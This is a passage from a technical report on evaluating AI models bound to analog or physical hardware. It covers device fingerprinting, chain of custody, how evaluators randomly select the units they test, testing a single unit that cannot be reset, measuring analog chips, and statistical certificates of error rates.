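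Evaluators can easily mistake a contractual limit for a physical one, and a developer has some reason to let them. A developer's claim that a chip's internal activity cannot be sent to evaluators may be true of a circuit that settles as a whole, but it is false of a hybrid chip whose converters digitise every layer, where the developer has decided not to send it. Evaluators can tell the difference by asking what the developer's own engineers do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving outsiders the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments. If those employees can read a layer's activations, pause the device or load an earlier state, then it is physically possible, and an evaluator who cannot do the same is restricted by the contract.

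## Confirming that the device tested is the device in use

Customers and regulators can rely on an evaluation only if they are dealing with the model the evaluators tested. Evaluators can check this for a digital model by comparing files, but for a device-bound model they have to recognise a particular object, perhaps months later and after other people have had custody of it. Hardware security engineers identify chips by their manufacturing flaws, which serve as fingerprints, and measurement laboratories have procedures for tracking instruments that travel. The evidence on fingerprints comes from memory chips, graphics processors and small memristor arrays.

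### How to identify a digital model

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Evaluators can therefore publish the hash of the weight file they tested, and anyone with access to the file in use can compute its hash and compare the two.

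A hash identifies a file but does not show which file produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that does show this. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that depends on the model's weights but does not reveal them. It then sends each response with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that evaluators have the same problem as customers, since they cannot otherwise confirm that the provider is serving the model they tested. If evaluators record the commitment during their tests, customers can check later proofs against it.

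Anthropic and its partners tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. According to Pogorelec, the commitment took about 39 minutes to compute, and the proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. The provider does most of the computation. Answering with proofs took about 72 times as much processor time as answering without them, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. A provider could save money by proving only some of its answers, as long as someone else chooses which ones after the provider has sent them.

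Other methods take fewer resources but have their own requirements. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes processors that sign a certificate of the code they are running. An auditor can compare this certificate with published fingerprints of the code, but has to trust the processor's maker. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact record of the network's internal activity, designed so that slightly different values give similar records. The method detected every altered model, prompt or numerical precision in the paper's tests, but the checker needs a copy of the model to compute the same activity.

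### Why exact comparison fails for an analog device

Read noise prevents an evaluator from getting a repeatable hash of an analog chip by reading the conductance of every cell and rounding it to the nearest level. Suppose the chip has 10 million cells, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of rounding to a different level on a second reading. The chance that every cell comes out the same is then about 1 in 22,000, and a single difference changes the whole hash. Coarser rounding does not solve the problem, because some cells will still lie close to a boundary between levels.

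Proofs of inference fail for a related reason. FlashProve shows that an answer follows from the committed weights by exact arithmetic, which an analog chip does not do. TopLoc suits analog devices better because it tolerates small differences, but the checker needs a copy of the model to compute from, and an individually trained device has none. A signed certificate could cover the digital part of a hybrid chip, such as its control program, but not the conductances in its arrays. Evaluators therefore have to compare noisy measurements and decide how much disagreement to accept.

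### Recognising a device by its flaws

A *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, is an object that gives repeatable outputs determined by random manufacturing flaws. *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that have the same design but run at slightly different speeds. A *challenge* selects two loops, and the *response* is 1 or 0 depending on which is faster. On an analog array, a challenge could be a pattern of input voltages, and the response could record which of two columns carried more current.

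During *enrolment*, while the evaluator has the device, they send it many random challenges and store the responses privately. To check a device later, the evaluator repeats some of these challenges and counts how many responses differ from the record. Noise causes even the right device to get some wrong, so the evaluator sets a threshold and accepts any device whose count does not exceed it. Raising the threshold makes the evaluator less likely to reject the right device (*false rejection*) but more likely to accept a wrong one (*false acceptance*). The evaluator should use each challenge in only one check, so that nobody can replay an old response.

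In good designs, responses from the same device are much more alike than responses from different devices. Park and Kim (2026), in *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape*, tested ten independently configured instances of a small memristor array. Repeated responses from one instance differed in 0.79% of bits, while those from different instances differed in 49.91%, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. Başer, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation*, tested 112 ordinary computer memory chips that were not designed for this purpose. The overlap between two responses, measured as a share of everything that appeared in at least one of them, averaged 89% to 95% for the same device and 2% to 4% for different devices.

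There is less evidence on how often such checks reach the wrong decision. Park and Kim ran 10,000 authentications in an emulation of their hardware, without error correction, and 1.34% failed. *Towards a Supply Chain Management System for Counterfeit Mitigation* (2019) used 17 devices and ten challenges per check, and the wrong device sometimes passed. According to *Set-based Obfuscation for Strong PUFs against Machine Learning Attacks* (2018), most practical uses need both error rates (rejecting the right device and accepting the wrong one) at or below one in a million, but the smallest design in that study reached only about 1 in 1,150.

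In *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT*, Lehn, Ahr and Schotten (2026) measured false rejection on six microcontrollers but calculated false acceptance from a model. Six devices give only 15 pairs to compare, far too few to measure a rate of one in a million. Evaluators of a rare and expensive analog device would have the same difficulty.

Researchers have also fingerprinted the processors that run AI. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each of the 142 computing units in a graphics processor takes to fetch data from a shared cache. Two L40s had almost identical averages, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the units differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. An hour at full load left the pattern unchanged. The study compared only two chips, and an evaluator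 would need permission to run a program on the processor.

Some other fingerprints identify only a type of hardware. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues counted the clock cycles a processor needs for a series of operations and got the same result for several Nvidia processor models, including the RTX 3080 and the A40. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only an AI model's replies to prompts, but the method distinguishes three types of processor, not individual units.

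An evaluator has to check the device's owner, but authentication schemes usually assume that the owner wants to prove the device's identity and that an outsider wants to fake it. A developer that has had the device for months can record its responses or train a model to predict them, and Garcia-Bosque and colleagues write that most proposed designs are vulnerable to such models. Fingerprints taken from the start-up state of a memory chip are especially easy to copy because the complete set of responses fits in memory, as *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) notes.

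A developer could also pass the challenges to the genuine device while a different one answers customers. To rule this out, evaluators have to go to the device, apply the challenges with their own instruments, and trace the connection from the device to the service that customers use. They should take the fingerprint from the arrays that do the computing, because an identification chip soldered beside the arrays identifies only itself, and someone could move it to another board.

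### An illustrative calculation of the error rates

Suppose the right device disagrees with its enrolment record on 2% of challenges, and a different device of the same design disagrees with that record on 8%. The 8% is far below the 50% expected of a purpose-built PUF, but it is plausible if the challenges are ordinary inputs and the devices share weights, because such devices are meant to give the same answers. The evaluator sends 500 challenges and accepts any device that disagrees with the record on at most 25.

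If each challenge is independent of the others, the probability of exactly *k* disagreements is

C(500, *k*) *p<sup>k</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>500−*k*</sup>

where *p* is the disagreement rate and C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* challenges out of 500. *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016) uses the same formula to calculate false acceptance. The right device is expected to disagree 10 times. Adding up the probabilities from 26 upwards gives a false rejection rate of 0.0014%, or about 1 in 73,000. A different device is expected to disagree 40 times, and adding up the probabilities from 0 to 25 gives a false acceptance rate of 0.58%, or about 1 in 170. This threshold therefore protects an honest developer much better than it protects the public.

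Drift increases the right device's disagreement with its old record:

| Disagreement rate of the right device | Expected disagreements | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (at enrolment) | 10 | 0.0014% |
| 3% | 15 | 0.55% |
| 4% | 20 | 10.8% |
| 5% | 25 | 44.7% |

The false acceptance rate stays at 0.58% as long as other devices still disagree on 8% of challenges. An evaluator who expects the right device to drift to 4% disagreement might raise the limit to 32 disagreements. The higher limit cuts false rejection from 10.8% to 0.4% but raises false acceptance to 10.6%. Sending more challenges works better. With 2,000 challenges and a limit of 115, both error rates are below 1 in 10,000 even after the drift.

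Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Başer and colleagues found correlated responses within the same region of a memory chip, so they took only one response from each region as a precaution. When errors tend to occur together, both error rates are usually higher than the formula predicts, so evaluators should test the threshold on actual devices where they can.

The speed of drift depends on the hardware. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) followed 16 small computer boards for two years under normal conditions, and the number of bits that differed from the original record rose by 19.3%. The same increase would raise the 2% in the example to about 2.4% and the false rejection rate to roughly 1 in 4,000, which is still tolerable. But those boards used digital memory. Phase-change cells can drift noticeably within days, and comparing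 two columns cancels only the loss they share.

Temperature also affects how well a device matches its record. Başer and colleagues enrolled devices at 50°C and found that the worst matches deteriorated steadily as they raised the temperature to 85°C. They recommend enrolling each device at several temperatures. Evaluators can also renew the record at every visit, so that only drift since the last visit affects the match.

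### Hardware, learned content and operating condition

A successful match shows that the hardware is the same, but not that the device still holds what it had learned when the evaluators tested it. The developer may have written new weights into the chip, or the device may have kept learning on its own, and a fingerprint based on permanent flaws would not change in either case. Legitimate retuning, however, could change a fingerprint taken from the weight cells enough to cause a false rejection. *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security* states that the variations behind a fingerprint must stay stable after manufacture. Transistors, converters and permanently stuck cells are therefore better sources than cells that the developer expects to rewrite.

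Evaluators have to check the learned content separately, and the method depends on the kind of device. For a shared-weight device, they can read the cells and compare them with the weight file, allowing for the usual error in writing the weights. For a tuned device, they can also hash any added weights that the chip stores digitally. An individually trained device has no such file, so evaluators would have to record its internal voltages, if they can reach them, and its answers to a private set of questions. They should ask each question several times to measure how much the answers normally vary. The most useful questions are those where the device's top answers are nearly tied, because a small change in its weights is more likely to alter the result.

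Overall accuracy does not reliably reveal a change. *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory* (Park, Koo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which one layer consists of a flash chip's own irregularities. In simulations based on measurements from commercial chips, the network classified heartbeats with about 80% accuracy, but this fell to about 20% when the researchers substituted another chip's layer. In a different version of the network, which read handwritten digits, replacing one of the deeper layers made almost no difference to accuracy, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed the replacement.

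A device can behave differently if its operating conditions change, even when its hardware and learned content stay the same. Evaluators should record the temperature, supply voltage, time since calibration and correction settings during the test, and state the range over which they expect the result to hold. Someone then has to confirm that the device in use stays within that range. The correction settings and control software are usually digital, so comparing hashes is enough to check that they match those used in the test.

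Wear is harder to measure, but a fingerprint can give some indication of it. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) describes identifying second-hand chips by the effects of ageing on their start-up memory. Only a small fraction of the responses were sensitive to ageing, so the evaluator would have to select those in advance. The certification rules should set how large a change in learning or condition requires a new test.

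### Custody and transport

Evaluators also need ordinary records, because a fingerprint does not show what happened to the device between two checks. They can use a serial number to link a test report, a repair log and a delivery note to one unit. However, the number identifies only the label or memory that carries it, and a technician can fit a different board behind the same label. Evaluators should therefore record the serial numbers of the case, main boards and chips, and photograph the interior.

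A numbered seal across the case shows whether somebody has opened it, provided that the seal is hard to copy and someone compares it with the original photographs. It does not reveal changes made through the device's data connection. A custody record covers some of what a seal misses by listing everyone who has had charge of the device, when each handover took place, and when they switched it on, updated it or recalibrated it. For cultured neurons, the record would also have to cover feeding and temperature.

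In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same instrument in turn to find out whether their results agree. A coordinating laboratory measures the instrument before it leaves and again when it returns, to check whether it changed on the way. In a long comparison, the instrument also comes back partway through. If the coordinating laboratory's measurements agree, differences between the other laboratories' results are probably due to their methods.

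Laboratories judge the size of a difference by comparing it with the uncertainty of the measurements. A common score is

*E<sub>n</sub>* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*U*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *U*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the two results and *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are their uncertainties, usually at about 95% confidence. A score between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. Suppose a device makes errors on 4.0% of a fixed test before shipping and 4.3% on its return, with an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points each time. The size of the score is 0.3 divided by 0.57, or 0.53, which gives no sign of a change. If the second result were 5.0%, the score would be 1.77, and the evaluators could not tell which state of the device their own tests had measured.

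For a borrowed AI device, the evaluator and developer could agree on a short set of questions and electrical measurements to run before departure, on arrival, at the end of testing and after the return journey. Comparing the results would let them tell damage in transit from changes caused by the testing. Temperature and shock recorders in the crate would help explain a failed check. The developer would see these questions, so the evaluator should keep the main test questions separate.

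### Who chooses the specimen

A device can pass all these checks and still be atypical, because the developer may have picked its best unit. Suppose the developer has made 50 units, whose error rates are normally distributed with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of the 50 would have an error rate of about 2.9% on average. The evaluator could measure that unit perfectly and still mislead customers about what they are buying. The developer may not mean to deceive anybody, since engineers naturally like to demonstrate the unit that works best.

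Random selection by the evaluator removes most of this advantage. The developer first supplies a complete list of serial numbers, and the evaluator then draws from it using random numbers that the developer could not have predicted. The evaluator should seal and enrol the chosen units before anyone can recalibrate or exchange them. If the developer says that a chosen unit is unavailable, the report should say so and give the reason, because a developer that can reject selections can still influence the result. A random draw can also pick an unusually good unit, which is one reason to test several. The number needed depends on the claim and on how much the units vary.

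Evaluators should compare the list with factory output and delivery records, because a developer could leave poor units off it or describe them as prototypes or spares. They also have to decide which units count. Leaving out chips that fail a factory test is fair if the developer scraps all of them and applies the same test to everything it sells. Adding a stricter test only for units that might go to an evaluator would bias the draw.

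When only one device exists, evaluators cannot select one at random, but the developer can still schedule the evaluation for just after a calibration. Evaluators can respond by choosing the dates themselves, giving short notice and testing at different points in the calibration cycle.

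## Testing a device that cannot be copied or reset

Every question to a device-bound model goes to the same object, which may still carry the effects of earlier questions. Evaluators therefore have to plan the whole test as one sequence that they can run only once. The evidence on how to do this comes from small analog chips and simulations of them, from digital agents that keep memory between tasks, and from psychology and medicine, where researchers also test individuals they cannot copy.

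### A procedure for one unit

The evaluators first record the device's identity, its operating settings, how much it has been used, and whether it is still learning. They also record its answers to a reference set of questions, which they will repeat throughout the test. Running this set several times before the main test shows them how much the answers vary through noise alone and whether the device is already changing.

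The evaluators keep the temperature and supply voltage within stated limits and agree with the developer that nobody will recalibrate the device during the test. If the device cannot run for the whole test without recalibration, each recalibration starts a new period with its own reference runs, and the evaluators report the periods separately.

Evaluators should draw each day's questions at random from the whole test. If they asked all the chemistry questions in the first week and all the programming questions in the fifth, they could not tell a weakness in programming from the effects of a month's drift in the device. Anything that might alter the device, such as extra training or opening the case, should come last, so that the other results apply to the device as it arrived.

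Suppose the reference set has 240 questions that take 30 seconds each, so one run takes two hours. The evaluators repeat the run every day and compare each answer with the one from the first run. On a stable device, noise should change answers from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Suppose 14 answers have changed, 12 of them from right to wrong. If both directions are equally likely, the chance of a split at least that uneven is 1.3%, which is good evidence of a change if the evaluators make only one comparison. But if they make 35 daily comparisons at a 1.3% threshold, they could get a false alarm in more than a third of tests on a stable device. A daily threshold of 0.14% would keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%.

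Gradual change is easier to see across many runs. Syed and colleagues fitted a drift curve to repeated readings of their phase-change cells and treated the scatter around it as read noise. Evaluators can analyze the daily reference scores the same way.

A report might state that unit 14 gave dangerous instructions in 3 of 100,000 attempts between 3 March and 10 April, at 22 to 24°C, with its learning switched off. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 7.8 in 100,000, assuming independent attempts and a constant failure rate. If the reference runs show drift, the result is an average over all the states the device passed through, and the device may have failed more often than that average on the last day.

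### One device instead of a thousand copies

At 30 seconds each, 100,000 attempts take about 35 days on a device that handles one at a time. A thousand copies of a digital model would finish in 50 minutes. The daily reference runs add another three days to the single device's test.

Some analog memories change noticeably in that time. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports measurements of floating-gate cells, a relative of flash memory, 10, 30 and 60 days after programming. Adjusting the read voltage largely corrected the average loss, but the drift also had a random part that differed between cells. In simulations for *Efficient Nonlinear Function Approximation in Analog Resistive Crossbars for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), accuracy began to fall after about 1,000 seconds and had fallen by up to 6% after 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.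 Other technologies are steadier. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) reports no change in the spread of conductances among 100 devices on one chip two months after they were programmed.

Being unable to test copies in parallel matters most when evaluators are looking for rare failures. If they see no failures in *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as long.

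| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Time on one device | Time on 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours | 90 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 days | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 104 days | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2.9 years | 25 hours |

If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the 35-day test has a 37% chance of finding no failures at all.

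Evaluators can get more from each question by measuring how close the model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to estimate the highest among a much larger number of prompts. In their method, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. The negative natural logarithm has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by that factor, the probability will be 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

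Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, using prompts that asked for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third of their forecasts for the worst single prompt were too low. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who invents a new approach.

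On a single device, 900 prompts at 30 seconds each would take seven and a half hours. But this saving depends on access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, which let Jones and colleagues calculate an elicitation probability in one pass. An evaluator who sees only answers would have to repeat each prompt many times. Collecting 100 answers to each of a thousand prompts would bring the total back to 100,000 attempts, and 100 answers would often miss a behavior with a probability below 1%.

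Repeated estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports five repeated runs of two methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. Estimates for the same output typically differed by a quarter or less between runs, but the errors varied between outputs by factors of about 4 to more than 1,000. An evaluator with one device has little spare time to check such estimates by brute force.

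Repeated attempts at the same prompt also carry less information than attempts at different prompts. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same prompt. With 100 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 100,000 attempts are worth about 9,200 independent ones. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used five attempts at each of 15 tasks. Intervals that allowed for the grouping of attempts by task were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that ignored it. The researchers calculated the wider intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's five attempts together.

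### When the test changes the device

In a device that keeps learning, each test question is also a training example. Suppose the device gives a harmful answer early in the test, receives a correction and never does so again. The evaluators count one failure in 100,000 attempts, although the device may have been far more likely to fail when they received it. The count can also overstate the original failure rate, if one successful trick makes the next one easier. In both cases, the chance of failure depends on earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent and the simple bound of 3/*n* no longer holds.

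Researchers who test digital agents with memory can reset that memory and start again. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) creates a fresh, isolated memory for every test episode. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) lets memory build up while a coding agent works through 500 software tasks in a fixed order, but runs the sequence four times for each configuration. A learning device that cannot be reset could go through the sequence only once without having already learned from it, so evaluators could not tell how much of the result was due to chance.

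The test in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) is closer to what evaluators of such a device would face. Nobody repairs the assistant's files and applications between sessions, so an early error can remove something that a later task needs, and several recorded failures may come from one mistake. The order of events matters too, as *RoutePrism* (2026) shows for agents whose memory supplies different material when the same experiences arrive in a different order.

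*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025), a review of test construction, reports that people's scores rise by an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when they retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version. When the alternate version changes only surface features, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. The gains can last for years but do not extend to broader abilities. If devices learn in a similar way, rewording the reference questions will not prevent these gains, and a device's score may rise without the device becoming more capable.

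Practice can also hide deterioration. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* warns that clinicians who do not correct for practice will underestimate a patient's decline. Likewise, practice on the reference questions could offset the effect of drift on a device's reference score, so the score would stay level while the device got worse at everything else. Using new questions in each test helps, at least with people. In *Feasibility of Digital Memory Assessments in an Unsupervised and Remote Study Setting*, volunteers took weekly memory tests for up to 12 weeks without seeing any item twice, and the researchers found minimal practice effects or none.

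Evaluators could borrow the N-of-1 trial from medicine, in which a single patient switches several times between a treatment and a comparison, usually in random order. They could alternate blocks of ordinary questions with blocks of attempted manipulation to find out whether the manipulation has a lasting effect. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a trial gets its statistical power from repeated measurements instead of additional patients. But successive measurements of one subject tend to be correlated, and ordinary t-tests assume that they are not. The paper cites a review in which 83.8% of published medical N-of-1 trials ignored this correlation, so evaluators should not copy the usual analysis.

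Doctors deal with carry-over, the lingering effect of an earlier treatment, by leaving a gap for the drug to wash out. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* requires carry-over to have ended before the next assessment. A device that learns may never meet this requirement, because its changed weights may not return to their old values. Analysts can instead discard the first results in each block, but *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* notes that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long carry-over lasts.

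*Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* describes a simple check for carry-over. In one version, 400 measurements fall into eight blocks of 50, four for each treatment, and the analyst compares a treatment's first block with the average of its three later blocks. A difference suggests carry-over. Drift in an analog device would produce the same pattern, so the evaluators would also need a measure of drift that learning does not affect, such as readings from cells the device does not adjust.

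### What each remedy costs

Random ordering stops one kind of question from always following another, so carry-over does not consistently favour or penalise any kind. Carry-over still adds scatter to all the results, and a unique device goes through only one of the possible orders. Random ordering also breaks up long, connected exchanges, so evaluators may miss behaviour that develops only over many related requests. They can reduce this risk by shuffling whole conversations instead of single questions.

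Running the reference set takes testing time, and a device that learns may become familiar with the questions. Evaluators can replace some of them with new questions of equal difficulty, but they normally have to try the new questions on other models first to establish that the difficulty is equal. Even when the reference score clearly changes, evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether learning, drift or temperature caused the change.

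Switching learning off makes the attempts much closer to independent. In the transistor circuits that Pandey and colleagues study, this would mean stopping the updates to the gate voltages, but cultured neurons have no switch for learning. A test with learning off describes the frozen device, which may perform differently from the one customers use. *MemBodied* (2026) reports such a difference for a robotics model trained with its memory reset before each episode. The model's average success over five tasks was 50.0% with resets and 36.8% when its memory was carried over, although success on one task improved. A test with resets would have overestimated the robot's average success in continuous use by 13 percentage points.

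Evaluators can also use a *sister device*, a second unit of the same design, for tests that would permanently alter the original. They could retrain the sister device, attack it for weeks or take it apart. The developer loses a unit, and the findings are about the sister device rather than the original, so this method is much weaker when each device is trained individually.

If a device's learning can be switched off, the best plan is probably to do most of the testing with it off and then switch it on for a long run of realistic use. The evaluators would treat that run as a single observation of how the device develops, however many questions it contains.

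### Measuring inside an analog chip

Evaluators with white-box access can measure the current from each column of an analog array. They can find the conductance of a single cell by applying a voltage to its row alone. In *OTTER*, Chen, Storelli and colleagues (2026) read the cells of a small research chip with 0.2-volt pulses lasting 10 microseconds. At that speed, the pulses for ten million cells would take 100 seconds, so accuracy is a bigger problem than time.

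Much of the error comes from the amplifier and converter at the end of the column. *HARP* (Choi, Yoo et al., 2026) reduces this error by reading cells together in patterns. For two cells with conductances *a* and *b*, the instrument measures *a* + *b* and then, with the voltage on the second cell reversed, *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the two readings gives *a*, and half the difference gives *b*. Each estimate uses both readings, so the variance due to instrument noise is half that of a single direct reading. Reading a column of *N* cells in *N* patterns divides this variance by *N*, so for 64 cells the typical error from instrument noise is eight times smaller.

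Choi and colleagues designed the method for checking weights as they are written. In their simulations with severe read noise, ordinary checking reduced an image classifier's accuracy by more than 20%, compared with 0.6% for patterned checking. An evaluator could use the same patterns to inspect a finished chip if the developer lets them control the voltage on every row.

Even a perfect instrument would leave some doubt about a cell's weight, because the measured value can depend on how the cell is read. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a 16-by-16 array of floating-gate cells. When neighbouring rows were active together, electrical coupling made each cell conduct less than it did alone. A large total current also lowered the column voltage, which reduced conduction further.

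Filippeschi and colleagues estimated the weights in four ways and used each set to predict the chip's response to new images. The best set came from fitting the weights to the chip's responses to 512 similar images. With these weights, the predicted signal was 32.6 times as large as the error, or 67.1 times when the calculation also allowed for the coupling and the voltage loss. Evaluators should therefore measure weights with inputs like those the device receives in use. But this approach is seriously limited for finding rare failures, because a rare input may activate an unusual combination of rows, and the effective weights for that input could differ from the measured ones.

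Reading can also change what a cell stores. In *A Fully Automated Platform for Evaluating ReRAM Crossbars*, Pelke, Staudigl and colleagues (2024) tested a 12-by-7 array of resistive memory with 100,000 reads per cell. Some cells held their state, but unstable ones switched from high to low resistance after fewer than ten reads. Lower voltages helped, as did reading in the *reset* direction, the direction used to raise a cell's resistance. Chen and colleagues read their chip in that direction for the same reason. Evaluators who bring their own instruments need to know the safe direction and voltage before connecting them.

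Answering ordinary questions also reads the weights. A device that produces 100 tokens a second, using every weight for each token, would read each cell about 300 million times in a 35-day test. *FLINT* (2026) states that a block of digital flash memory needs rewriting after roughly 100,000 to 1 million reads. That limit depends on how storage chips apply voltage to the cells they are not reading, so it does not apply directly to analog arrays. The developer should still supply an equivalent figure for its device, because rewriting analog cells slightly changes the model, whereas rewriting digital flash restores the exact data.

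White-box methods that use gradients are also harder to apply. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) reports that many physical systems offer no straightforward way to extract gradients. Engineers often calculate them from a digital twin, a software model of the hardware, and for training these gradients only have to point in roughly the right direction. Evaluators could use a twin to search for prompts that cause failures, then try the most promising ones on the device. An inaccurate twin would waste some of their time, but any failure they confirmed on the device would be real. Finding no failures on the twin would be much weaker evidence, because the device may have flaws that the twin lacks.

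White-box testing of an analog array is therefore possible but approximate, and some physical networks allow much less access to their internals. In reservoir computing, for example, engineers train only a simple output layer and treat the untrained physical system as a black box. An evaluator could read the output layer exactly and still know little about the physical system.

### RACE-AIMC: a certificate for one frozen device

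An evaluator can bound a device's error rate without understanding its internals. *RACE-AIMC* (Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, 2026) presents a way to certify one analog chip, chosen from a pool of imperfect ones, that answers only when its confidence is high enough. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden tested the method on six simulated chips holding the same image classifier. The chips' noise and share of stuck cells ranged from mild to severe, but these settings were not fitted to measurements of real chips.

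The method uses three separate sets of labelled images:

- With 3,000 images, the evaluator compares each chip's outputs with those of the original digital network and calculates a correction for the chip's consistent errors.
- With another 2,000, the evaluator sets a confidence threshold for each chip and selects the chip that answers the most images for the energy it uses. Confidence here is the gap between the chip's two highest class scores. The chip passes less certain cases to a digital fallback.
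- The last 5,000 serve only for the certificate. The evaluator freezes the chip's correction and threshold, runs these images once and counts the errors among the accepted answers.

The certificate images should be separate because a threshold can fit the images used to choose it partly by luck. Reusing those images for the certificate could therefore overstate the chip's accuracy. For the same reason, an evaluator who fails a chip, adjusts the threshold and retests it needs new certificate images.

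The certificate itself is an exact binomial bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the chip makes *e* errors in *n* accepted answers, the 95% upper bound *U* is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing *e* errors or fewer:

Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>e</sup> C(*n*, *k*) *U<sup>k</sup>*(1 − *U*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> = 0.05

In one run, the selected chip accepted 70.90% of the 5,000 images, or about 3,545. It got 5.73% of these wrong, or about 203, which gives an upper bound of 6.41% on its true error rate for accepted images. A chip with a true error rate of 6.41% would make about 227 errors on average in 3,545 answers, and would make 203 or fewer only one time in 20. The chip passed because the bound was below the 10% target. The bound does not apply to the 29% of images that the chip did not accept.

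All five runs, each with a newly trained network, met the target, with upper bounds between 6.41% and 8.87%. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden had left a safety margin by choosing thresholds to meet a stricter 8% target. When they chose thresholds for 10% instead, the chips accepted more images, but only three of the five certificates passed. Each certificate also has a 5% risk of being wrong, so for five independent certificates, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 23%.

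The mildest chip won the selection every time, so Yousuf and Lueker-Boden repeated the procedure with the better chips withdrawn:

| Chips available | Average share of images accepted | Certificates that met the 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 70.88% | 5 of 5 |
| Without the mildest | 59.27% | 5 of 5 |
| Without the two mildest | 39.24% | 5 of 5 |
| Without the three mildest | 6.47% | 4 of 5 |

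The worse chips mostly stayed within the error limit by answering less often. A buyer who saw only the certified error rate could mistake a nearly useless chip for a good one, so an evaluator also has to report the share of answers accepted. Accepting fewer answers also makes the upper bound on the error rate less precise. An observed error rate of 7% gives an upper bound of about 7.8% with 3,545 accepted answers, but close to 10% with 324, which is about 6.47% of 5,000.

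The guarantee assumes that the images the chip processes in use resemble those in the certificate set. An attacker who searches for images that fool the chip breaks that assumption. Drift and temperature changes also break it, and Yousuf and Lueker-Boden say that the certificate must be recalculated after either. This takes a long time on a slow device. At 30 seconds a question, 5,000 questions take 42 hours. A limit of 1 error in 10,000 would require about 30,000 accepted answers without a mistake, or more than ten days of testing after each recalibration.

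An individually trained device has no digital original for the correction step, but an evaluator could skip that step because the bound needs only answers that someone can mark right or wrong. The device must stay frozen, however. If it learns from the certificate questions, its error rate can change while the evaluator is counting errors, and if it learns afterwards, the certificate describes an earlier state of the device.

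## How much devices of the same design differ

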